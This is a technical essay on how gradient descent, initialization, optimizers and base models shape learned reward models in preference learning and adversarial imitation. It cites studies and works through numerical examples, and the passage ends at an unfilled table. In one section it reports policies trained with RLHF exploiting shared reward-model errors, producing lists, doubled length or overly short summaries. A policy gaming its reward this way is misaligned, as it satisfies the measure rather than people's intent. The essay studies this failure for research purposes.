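Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its accuracy x₁ and its length x₂ in hundreds of words. The reward is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training pair, the answer people preferred was one unit more accurate and a hundred words longer, so the two answers differ by d = (1, 1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss for each pair is log(1 + e^(−w·d)).

The gradient of this loss is −d/(1 + e^(w·d)), which is always a multiple of d. Each step therefore adds the same amount to both weights, and w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value throughout training. The table shows three sets of initial weights, each at two stopping times. The pair (1, −1) compares an answer with one that is a unit less accurate and a hundred words longer. A positive score means the reward model scores the more accurate answer higher.

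| Start | w at w·d = 4 | Score of (1, −1) | Score of (2, −1) | w at w·d = 20 | Score of (1, −1) | Score of (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | (10, 10) | 0 | 10 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 3) | −2 | −1 | (9, 11) | −2 | 7 |
| (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 2 | 5 | (11, 9) | 2 | 13 |

At w·d = 4, all three models give the preferred answer in every training pair a probability of 98.2%. The models are also indistinguishable on held-out pairs of the same kind. But on the pair (1, −1), one model scores both answers equally, one scores the longer answer higher, and one scores the more accurate answer higher. More training doesn't change these rankings, because the pair is at right angles to d.

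For the pair (2, −1), by contrast, the sign of the score depends on when training stops. When training starts from (0, 2), the score is −1 at the earlier stopping time and 7 at the later one. The sign changes at w = (2, 4), where the probability on the training pairs has risen only from 98.2% at the earlier stopping time to 99.8%.

The gradient shrinks as the fit improves. With a small, constant learning rate, the flip therefore comes after about eight times as many steps as the first stopping time, and reaching (9, 11) takes about ten million times as many. Plain gradient descent would never get there in practice, but the slowdown is much smaller for optimizers that enlarge the step when gradients are small.

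### Units, optimizers and weight decay

Measuring length in tens of words instead of hundreds changes d to (1, 10). Starting from zero, training now reaches w·d = 4 at w = (0.04, 0.40), and length accounts for 3.96 of the 4 points, or 99%. The answers, preferences and starting weights are the same as before, but the longer answer in the previously tied pair now scores 3.92 higher. This happens because gradient descent reaches w·d = 4 with the smallest possible change in the weights, and a feature with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect.

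Adam, the most common optimizer for deep networks, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. In the example it moves both weights by equal amounts and reaches about (0.36, 0.36), so length accounts for 91% of the difference. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows a similar effect on a small classification task with one of its two features multiplied by 20. After two million passes over the data, Adam and gradient descent both classified every training point correctly, but their boundaries differed. Switching optimizers to save time may therefore also change the reward.

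Weight decay shrinks the difference w₁ − w₂ along with the weights, and training on the pairs does not restore it. If the penalty is (μ/2)‖w‖² and t is the number of steps times the learning rate, the difference shrinks in proportion to e^(−μt). With μ = 0.009, the loss for d = (1, 1) has a single minimum, at (2, 2), and training eventually reaches it from any initial weights.

Weight decay can take a long time to erase the initial difference between the weights. A run without decay gets from (0, 2) to (1, 3) by about t = 25. In that time, a decay of 0.009 would shrink the difference only from −2 to −1.6. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, 99% of the difference remains after 10,000 steps. The reward also still depends on the choice of units. For d = (1, 10), weight decay leads from every start to the same reward, in which length counts for 99%.

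### The nearest solution

The example is a case of a general result. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, study linear models under losses that have a finite minimum, such as the squared loss. They show that if gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to the initial weights. As with two features, every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can't move in any direction that the inputs don't span. Step size and batch size don't affect which fit it reaches.

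For some other optimizers, the solution does depend on the learning rate. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with a single data point in which natural gradient descent, which rescales its steps according to the local geometry, reaches different solutions at different learning rates.

Deep networks are not linear in their weights, but a very wide one is nearly so, because each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, derive what such a network has learned at the end of training:

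final function = F(y) + h₀ − F(h₀).

Here h₀ is the network's random initial output. F(y) is the function the network would learn from the training labels y if its initial output were zero everywhere, and F(h₀) is the function it would learn if the labels were instead h₀'s values at the training inputs. Training therefore removes the part of h₀ that the network would learn from those values and leaves the rest. In a reward network, the rest is a random reward in places the data don't cover.

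Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units each, trained on ten points from a sine curve. The formula accurately predicted the network's output between the points. It also worked on a data set of house prices, with 400 examples for training and 106 for testing.

They propose antisymmetrical initialization, which makes two copies of the network with identical initial weights and uses the difference of their outputs, divided by √2. The outputs cancel at the start, so the initial output h₀ is zero, and the copies then train separately. This made the test error on the house prices much smaller. In an experiment on handwritten digits, it also sped up training and improved accuracy with the cross-entropy loss, which is common in classification but not covered by the theory.

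With h₀ removed, F alone determines the reward off the support. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) derives F for wide networks with one hidden layer. Among all functions that fit the data, training ends near the one whose change from h₀ has the least total squared curvature, where the distribution of the initial weights determines how much curvature counts at each point. With a single input and suitable uniform distributions, curvature counts equally everywhere, and the change is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. With standard Gaussian weights and biases, curvature at x = 2 counts 25 times as much as at x = 0. Even the reward between two demonstrations can therefore depend on whether the programmer chose a uniform or a Gaussian distribution.

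The result holds only for the squared loss, and only after a suitable straight line is subtracted from the labels. With a one-dimensional input, it covers only the range between the smallest and largest training inputs, so it doesn't determine the reward at x = 3 in the earlier example, where the learner data is at x = 0 and the expert data is at x = 1.

### The largest margin

Preference models and most discriminators use the logistic loss, which has no minimum at finite weights if the reward can order every training pair correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts regression, which selects a particular solution, with separable classification, which selects only a direction. The weights keep growing, and the theorems describe their direction.

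Soudry and colleagues prove that for linear models on separable data, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate gives

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that puts every training example at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary, which makes it the separator with the largest margin. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. Since the first term grows without limit, w/‖w‖ converges to the direction of ŵ from any start. A linear reward under the Bradley–Terry model is logistic regression on the differences d, so the theorem applies to it directly.

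In the two-feature example, the starting weights matter however long training runs. There ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), and ρ retains the initial difference w₁ − w₂. The pair (1, −1) is a tie under ŵ, so ρ alone determines its score, which stays at −2 when training starts from (0, 2). On other pairs the start loses its influence very slowly. The angle between w and ŵ is 27° at (1, 3) and still 6° at (9, 11), after ten million times as much training.

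*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the result to networks in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. Once the training loss is low enough that every training example must be classified correctly, a smoothed version of the margin relative to the size of the weights never decreases. The weights then approach directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin.

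A direction that satisfies those conditions may not have the largest margin. A network may also have many such directions, so the initial weights can again determine which one it approaches. The theorem also assumes separable data. This assumption fails if two people label the same pair in opposite ways, because no reward can match both labels.

### Stopping as a penalty

Stopping early has an effect similar to a penalty on the weights. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient descent in infinitely small steps with ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖² to the squared loss. If gradient descent stops at time t = 1/λ, its expected error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. For example, stopping at time 100 is roughly comparable to a penalty with λ = 0.01.

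Ridge regression and early stopping can still learn different weights, because the comparison is between their errors. Ridge regression pulls the weights towards zero, whereas early stopping leaves them near their initial values. If the weights start at (0, 2), ridge regression would reduce w₁ − w₂ to zero, and early stopping would keep it at −2.

Jin and Montúfar find the corresponding result for wide networks. At any stopping time, the network approximately minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the curvature of its change from h₀, with a strength inversely proportional to training time. If training stops early, the reward network will tend to have learned the broad trends in the data but not the sharp boundaries. Like a gradient penalty, early stopping therefore suits tasks with smooth rewards better than tasks whose rewards change abruptly.

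### When the learning rate matters

In the linear examples, a small learning rate affected only how long training took. In a network, a feature usually affects the reward through several weights. In the simplest case, each feature's weight is a product, w = uv, as in a two-layer network with one hidden unit per feature.

Suppose u = 2 and v = 0 for accuracy, and u = 0.5 and v = 0 for length. Both products are zero, so the initial reward is zero everywhere. But w changes at a speed proportional to u² + v², so the weight on accuracy grows 16 times as fast. When w·d reaches 4, the weights are 3.76 for accuracy and 0.24 for length. If the initial values of u were swapped, the reward would depend mostly on length. So outside the very wide networks that the theory assumes, antisymmetrical initialization doesn't remove the influence of the initial weights, even though it makes the initial output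 zero.

The learning rate affects how long such imbalances last. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues point out in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (2026) that infinitely small steps never change u² − v². A step with learning rate η multiplies it by 1 − η²g², where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. If g stays at 1, then 100 steps at η = 0.1 leave 37% of the imbalance, and 1,000 steps at η = 0.01 leave 90%, although the total training time (η times the number of steps) is the same.

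Random batches keep g from settling at zero, so the imbalance continues to shrink after the fit has stopped improving. Assuming that the imbalance changes much more slowly than w, Aladrah and colleagues conclude that this favours values of w near zero. If so, a higher learning rate could lead to a reward that relies on fewer features.

### Data that change with the learner

All these theorems assume a fixed data set. But in GAIL and AIRL, half of the discriminator's data come from the learner, whose behaviour changes during training, so the directions in which the discriminator's weights can move also change.

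An example with two features again shows the effect. Let the logit be w·x, with no constant term, and let every expert step have the features (1, 1). At first, the learner's steps have the features (0, 0), so they contribute no gradient. The expert's steps raise both weights equally, say from (0, 0) to (2, 2).

Suppose the learner then acquires the first feature, so its steps become (1, 0). The discriminator lowers w₁ to classify them as the learner's. Suppose also that the learner acquires the second feature when w₁ − w₂ has reached −2. Its steps are then the same as the expert's, so the best discriminator gives both a logit of zero. All gradients now lie along (1, 1), so w₁ + w₂ falls to zero while w₁ − w₂ stays at −2, which gives final weights of (−1, 1).

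A learner that acquires the features in the opposite order leaves the weights at (1, −1). Both discriminators fit their final data as well as possible, but each rewards the feature that the other penalizes. The demonstrations, initial weights and learning rate are the same in both cases, so fixing the initial weights alone doesn't make the discriminator's reward reproducible.

The margin theorem also stops applying during such a run. Expert and learner steps may be perfectly separable at first, but once they overlap, the logits that minimize the loss are finite. Even before then, the weights turn so slowly toward the direction the theorem predicts that the data will usually have changed long before they get close to it. The very low discriminator learning rates that worked best for Orsini and colleagues slow the weights further, so they probably preserve more of the initial function.

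### Which discriminator to keep

In this example, the final discriminator is also of little use for training a new policy. Its weights (−1, 1) give the beginner's step (0, 0) and the expert's step the same logit, 0, and give the half-finished step (0, 1) a higher logit, 1. The discriminator from the first phase would have ranked all three steps sensibly.

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, found the same problem on HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. They trained GAIL and saved its discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a policy on the true reward and stored its behaviour at each iteration, which gave them samples ranging from poor to good. They scored every sample with every saved discriminator. The early discriminators were better at identifying poor behaviour as the learner's, while those from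 the end of training gave poor behaviour higher rewards than good behaviour.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new data loses what it learned from old data. A discriminator is reliable only near the policies it recently trained against. The discriminator checkpoint saved with the best imitating policy may therefore be among the worst for starting to train a new policy.

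Their method, DARL, averages the rewards of all the saved discriminators:

r(s, a) = average of −log(1 − Dᵢ(s, a)) over the checkpoints i.

Saving a checkpoint every five iterations over 500 iterations gives about 100 discriminators. In the two-feature example, with logits as rewards, averaging the first and last checkpoints gives the weights (0.5, 1.5). The expert's step then scores 2 and the beginner's 0. Averaging restores the preference for both features, but the weights still depend on the order in which the learner acquired the features, since the opposite order gives (1.5, 0.5).

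Early discriminators contribute most of the differences in a plain average of the checkpoints' rewards. An early discriminator that separates expert and learner easily might give them rewards of 4.61 and 0.01, while a late one gives both about 0.69.

DARL is also meant to remove shaping. Two encoder networks, one for states and one for actions, transform the discriminator's inputs, and a penalty with weight η reduces the information that the encoded inputs carry about the next state. This should prevent shaping because the discriminator can't compute a shaping term if it can't predict the next state. Unlike AIRL with a state-only reward, DARL can still use the action. If η is too large, the penalty would also remove information that the reward needs.

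Luo and colleagues tested the rewards by changing the gravity in four simulated tasks to values drawn from a random set of 20 and training new policies with PPO. They measured reward consistency, the share of policy updates in which the returns under the learned and true rewards both rose or both fell. The table gives the means. They ran each baseline with at least three seeds and used only its discriminator at convergence.

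| Reward | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, trained on all past learner data | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GAIL with bottleneck | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL with state and action | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

DARL had the highest consistency in every task, although on Hopper it led GAIL with the bottleneck by only 0.06. Its policies earned true returns close to those of policies trained on the true reward. Training a single discriminator on all past learner data can reduce forgetting with less computation. This improved GAIL's consistency in three tasks but lowered it in HalfCheetah.

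The consistency scores probably exaggerate the differences between rewards, because each reward is judged on the policies it produced. If a policy improves steadily, both returns rise together at most updates. If it gets stuck, both returns fluctuate randomly, and the score drifts towards 0.5 even if the reward would rank very different policies correctly.

The table doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of the encoders either, but two further tests on HalfCheetah help. With η fixed at 0.01, saving discriminators more often generally gave better policies under changed gravity. With η = 0 and a checkpoint every five iterations, a new policy could learn in the original environment but learned nothing after gravity changed. So averaging seems to make the reward usable for training a policy from scratch, while the encoders were needed for the transfer. This comparison doesn't show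 whether averaging alone would make AIRL's reward network usable too.

The safest course when training GAIL or AIRL is to save discriminators throughout the run, along with samples of the learner's behaviour at the same points. Scoring the demonstrations and all the samples with each saved discriminator takes little compute. A discriminator that ranks early, clumsy behaviour above the demonstrations should not serve alone as the reward for a new policy, even if the learner was performing well when it was saved. A discriminator that passes this check can still give wrong rewards in new states.

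### Why reward models often get one epoch

The theorems fit a preference reward model more closely because its data set is fixed. People often train such models for about one epoch, a single pass over the comparisons, mainly to avoid memorization. Adding a third feature to the example shows why repeated passes encourage memorization.

Suppose that 999 of 1,000 pairs have d = (1, 1). In the remaining pair, the annotator mistakenly preferred the shorter, less accurate answer, which also contains a name that occurs nowhere else. With the name as a third feature, this pair's difference is (−1, −1, 1). If the weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, one pass raises w₁ + w₂ to about 5.3, but the weight on the name can't exceed 0.1 because that pair is used only once. After roughly 80 passes, the reward for the irrelevant name is large enough that the model ranks the shorter answer higher,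 matching the mistaken label. A deep network has more ways to single out one pair and could memorize it much sooner.

One pass is therefore enough to learn what many pairs have in common but too short to learn most individual exceptions. The exceptions it misses can include rare but correct preferences, because training treats them the same way as mistakes. A short run also leaves the reward close to its initial function, which for language models usually comes from pretrained weights.

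The usual signal for stopping is the loss on held-out data, but it mixes two effects. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, for 4,000 epochs without regularization:

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

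The validation loss more than doubled while the error fell by more than a quarter. As the weights grow, the classifier becomes more confident, even on the pictures it gets wrong, and the logistic loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using the error rate instead of the loss to decide when to stop training.

That advice makes sense for a classifier, where only the predicted class matters, but less so for a reward, because a policy trained on the reward responds to the size of reward differences. If a reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one, doubling all rewards doubles the bad answer's advantage relative to any fixed entropy bonus. The rising loss is then a useful warning, even if the share of correctly ordered pairs is still improving.

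The CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't establish how many epochs a reward model should train for. The classifier's accuracy could still improve a lot after 50 epochs, and images with mostly reliable labels differ from comparisons on which people disagree. The right number for a reward model will also depend on its learning rate and on how many comparisons reuse the same answer, since a reused answer affects the weights several times in one epoch. A better test than either validation measure alone would be to save several checkpoints and compare their scores on pairs in which features that usually go together do not, like the pair (2, −1) above.

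The effect of a remaining error depends on where the new policy starts. A robot that learns from scratch soon reaches states outside the support, whereas a language model usually starts from a policy whose answers already resemble those in the comparisons. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect the training of a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients.

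The guarantee requires the affected answers to have a very low initial probability, and the limit falls exponentially with training time T. If the answers' feature vectors have length at most 1 and the reward errors are at most 1, a combined initial probability below about one in a million guarantees that the policy's probabilities at T = 1 are within 0.01 of those under the correct reward. At T = 2, the limit is about four in a hundred billion. The bound is a worst case, so longer training may often do no harm, but after long training it guarantees little protection against reward errors off the support.

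## Choosing the base model and output head of a language reward model

To build a language reward model, a developer starts with a language model already trained on large amounts of text, called the base model, and adds an output head, a small part that turns the base model's internal state into a single number. The developer then fine-tunes the combined model on people's preferences between texts. The loss has the same form for any base model and head, but both choices affect how the reward model scores texts unlike those people compared.

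### Preference pairs and the free constant

Each training example consists of a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that a person preferred and an answer y⁻ that the person rejected. The base model turns the prompt and an answer into a hidden representation h(x, y), a long list of numbers, and a linear head computes the reward

r(x, y) = u·h(x, y).

Training adjusts the head's weights u and usually the base model too. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the reward difference r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) in each pair.

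Rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 therefore fit a pair exactly as well as rewards of 101.5 and 100.5. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that this free constant C(x) can differ between prompts. Adding C(x) is the simplest form of potential shaping. If the prompt is the state and the whole answer is one action that ends the episode, the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) reduces to −Φ(x).

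C(x) is harmless for many uses. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Adding C(x) to all n rewards doesn't change which answer is kept. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy π to maximize E[r] − λKL(π‖π₀), where the second term penalizes distance from the initial policy π₀. The optimal policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r/λ), so C(x) cancels when the policy is normalized.

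It does matter when someone combines several reward models. A cautious developer might score each answer by the lowest reward any model gives it, so that one model's error can't make a bad answer look good. Suppose A is the better of two new answers, and model 1 ranks them wrongly while model 2 ranks them correctly.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 2 | −2 |
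| Minimum | −1 | −2 |
| Model 2 with C(x) = 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Minimum of model 1 and the shifted model 2 | −1 | 1 |

Before the shift, the minimum is higher for A because model 2 gives B a very low reward. After the shift, model 2 still scores A above B by the same amount, but both minima come from model 1, so the final ranking repeats model 1's mistake. The median can fail in the same way, but the mean can't, because adding a constant to one model's rewards changes the mean of every answer equally.

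Eisenstein and colleagues remove this freedom by adding

η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

to the loss for each pair, with η = 0.01. (Their paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective that training maximizes, where it needs a minus.) Changing C(x) changes the sum of the two rewards but not their difference. For a prompt with one pair, the penalty therefore selects the version in which the rewards add up to zero, so 1.5 and 0.5 become 0.5 and −0.5. If people compared three answers and preferred a to b and b to c, both sums can be zero only if a and c have the same reward. In that case the penalty also pulls the best and worst answers slightly together.

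The zero point is a convention. A prompt with two excellent answers and a prompt with two terrible ones both end up with rewards centred on zero, so equal rewards on different prompts don't mean equal quality. The penalty also acts only on the training prompts, so on a new prompt the constant added to the rewards depends on how the network generalizes. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free constant.

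### Twenty-five reward models from one recipe

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how else reward models from the same recipe can differ by varying only the random seeds. They trained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). Copies of the same size differed only in their pretraining seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of text. Fine-tuning each copy with five further seeds gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

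The models learned from comparisons of Reddit post summaries in the TL;DR task and of replies by a digital assistant in the Helpfulness task. The table gives their accuracy on held-out comparisons and how often two models chose the same one of 16 answers.

| Task and size | Accuracy | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Same choice, same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 44.7% | 69.5% |
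| TL;DR, large | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 39.4% | 65.1% |
| TL;DR, XL | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Helpfulness, base | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 40.6% | 62.0% |
| Helpfulness, large | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 41.3% | 57.9% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 43.6% | 54.7% |

The accuracies within each row hardly vary, yet two models from different pretraining seeds choose different answers more than half the time. (Random choices would agree 6% of the time.) Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues' (2022) term for when models from one training recipe score alike on held-out data but differ on new data. The strong effect of the pretraining seed is consistent with gradient descent's tendency to preserve the aspects of the starting weights that the training data don't constrain.

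The rewards suggest that the top candidates often differ in quality, so it matters when models choose different ones. For large models on TL;DR, the best of 16 summaries scored 1.67 higher than an average summary under the model that chose it. The gain was 93% as large when scored by other models with the same pretraining seed, and 75% as large when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. Most of the apparent improvement therefore holds across models, but about a quarter of it depends on which copy of T5 the choosing model started from.

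Some of this disagreement is probably estimation error rather than a tie between consistent rewards. Two consistent rewards would agree on the preference probability of every pair in the support, which is a much stronger condition than equal accuracy. Two models that are each right about 69.3% of pairs could in principle disagree about 61.4% of them. Large models with different pretraining seeds disagreed 22% of the time even when choosing between only two summaries. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce estimation error but would not break a true tie. The experiment did not vary the number of comparisons, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from each.

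Raw scores can make reward models look more different than they are. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward heads shared one frozen copy of Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model, and learned from the same data. The variance of their scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14. Models that differ only in the prompt-dependent offset C(x) would also produce such variance. It would be fairer to subtract each model's average reward over several answers to the prompt before measuring the variance.

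### What ensembles repair

An ensemble combines several models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that had different pretraining seeds with ensembles of five that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning. They used a larger reward model, T5-XXL, as the judge. It was trained on the same preferences and had an accuracy of 79.5% on held-out TL;DR pairs.

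With XL models on TL;DR, when a single reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat a summary from the initial policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging rewards over fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging over pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. Taking the minimum over pretraining seeds, a more cautious rule, did worse than averaging over them, at 88.3%, although it did slightly better with the smallest models.

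RLHF usually moves a policy further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does, so it exposes more errors in the reward. The next table gives T5-XXL's average score for policies trained on TL;DR. A smaller λ lets the policy move further.

| Reward used in training | Large, λ = 0.03 | Large, λ = 0.01 | Base, λ = 0.03 | Base, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.51 | 1.43 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
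| Average over fine-tuning seeds | 1.66 | 1.56 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Average over pretraining seeds | 1.85 | 2.04 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

If the reward were right, optimizing the policy further against it should improve the policy. With large reward models, the score rose only for the average over pretraining seeds. With base models, it fell in all three rows, though least for that average. These scores may also be too high, because T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller models and can share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM-2-Large, a separate language model, to compare the answers, and found more cases in which further optimization made the policy worse.

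Some errors survived even in the best ensembles. After RLHF on Helpfulness, about half the answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the data. TL;DR summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. When the reward models judged whether a summary agreed with its source, the summaries became very short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the policy had moved to answers where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

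Disagreement within an ensemble shows how much the reward depends on the seed, but it doesn't detect when all members make the same choice between rewards that fit the data equally well. Rewarding the list format may be an example, since lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, and their frequency in the data therefore gave no reason to reward them.

### Values inherited from the base model

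The copies of T5 differed only by chance, but language models from different companies also differ in their architecture and training text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigate what reward models inherit from the language models they are built on. Using their main tool, exhaustive token search, they give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compute the reward of every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer. This ranks all one-token answers, including ones that a language model would almost never generate.

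An earlier study with this method compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest rewards to variants of "Love", while the one based on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". To test whether this difference was systematic, Christian and colleagues took ten leading public reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. They asked 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the best. For this comparison they scored words from psychologists' dictionaries rather than the whole vocabulary. One dictionary separates agency words, such as "success" and "skills", from communion words, such as "love" and "friends".

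When scoring words as the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten tokens with the highest rewards included, on average, 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. Both families put more communion than agency words at the top, but the base model affects the balance.

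Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the base models. Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words higher probability ranks than Gemma 2 2B did, even before instruction tuning. The researchers also calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. An RLHF policy π is proportional to π₀ exp(r/λ), so r equals λ log(π/π₀) up to a constant C(x). Any two language models therefore define a reward. The researchers weighted the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities to keep tokens that neither model would produce from dominating. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest except for a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

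Public reward models differ in size and training data as well as in base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data and settings for both. With Skywork, a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training, narrowed over the first few thousand of about 9,600 steps, and then levelled off without closing.

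They also used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a second data set, Unified Feedback. The gap shrank as the data grew, and they estimate that mitigating it takes about 100,000 pairs or more. Which of the two data sets they used made little difference.

Runs with more pairs also trained for more steps, from about 1,600 in the smallest run to about 13,000 in the largest, because each run made two passes over its data in batches of 16. The extra steps alone probably don't explain the improvement, because the gap in the Skywork run had stopped shrinking with thousands of steps left. The training runs used fixed seeds, so they don't show how much the gap would vary by chance.

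Training on more data did not always remove the bias. Two public reward models from another group, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. They were trained with a regularizer that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the bias. Christian and colleagues also tried a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The reward model built on it favoured communion words even more than Gemma's did, and training on about 100,000 pairs did not close its gap to the other two.

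The part of the Llama–Gemma gap that shrank with more data was estimation error, because the smaller samples contained too little information about how to rank these words. The remaining gap may also be estimation error, or the data may leave the ranking open, since people who compare chatbot answers rarely have to choose between "Love" and "Freedom". In that case, the base model determines the ranking. Training on all of the roughly 850,000 pairs in Unified Feedback would help to separate the two explanations.

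The base model also affects how a reward model scores writing style. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models ranked answers to 977 prompts by eight language models. Those based on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked their own family's answers higher than other reward models did, a small but statistically significant difference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also finds that reward models are sensitive to the style of particular language models, and warns that a policy can receive inflated rewards when its reward model has the same base. It therefore makes sense to check such a policy with a reward model from a different family.

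### Reading the reward from a head or from probabilities

The log-ratio between two language models can also serve as the reward during preference training. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) study this option in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An implicit reward model has no separate head and computes

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is usually a frozen copy of it from before training, and β is a fixed scale. An explicit reward model uses the linear head u·h(x, y). Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

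The implicit formula does not allow C(x) to be added to the reward. The probabilities π(y|x) add up to 1 over all possible answers, so the average of exp(r/β) over answers drawn from π_ref is always 1. Adding a nonzero constant to every reward would break this equality.

The two kinds of model also generalize differently. Suppose answers are one token long, training leaves the hidden representations fixed, and people preferred "Yes" to "No". In an implicit model, each token has its own weight vector. The difference between log π(Yes) and log π(No) depends only on these two tokens' vectors, because the normalizing sum cancels. Training therefore never changes the vectors for "Sure" and "Nope", and the reward difference between those two answers stays at zero.

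An explicit model scores every answer with the same vector u, and a training step moves u in the direction h(x, Yes) − h(x, No). If "Sure" has a representation similar to that of "Yes", and "Nope" has one similar to that of "No", the reward of "Sure" rises above that of "Nope" even though neither word occurred in training.

Razin and colleagues prove this for any set of one-token training pairs that both models can fit perfectly, given a small enough learning rate. On pairs of unseen tokens, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, counting each tie as half correct. The explicit model eventually orders correctly every pair that the largest-margin separator does, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. Both rewards fit all the training data, so the output head determines which one is learned.

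With longer answers, an implicit model can do worse than chance on paraphrases. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of its alternatives in the same position, and a paraphrase often uses those alternatives, so training on a good answer can lower the reward of another answer with the same meaning. To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained reward models to favour agreement. Both explicit and implicit models ordered the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were always right and the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, averaged over four small language models and three seeds.

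The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, again with three seeds. Razin and colleagues trained the models on either UltraFeedback, which contains general chat comparisons, or RewardMATH, which contains solutions to mathematical problems. They changed the wording of the UltraFeedback answers by paraphrasing them or translating them into French or Spanish. For RewardMATH, they instead used mathematical comparisons from another benchmark. They also tested the chat-trained models on mathematics and code, and the mathematics-trained models on chat and code.

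| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
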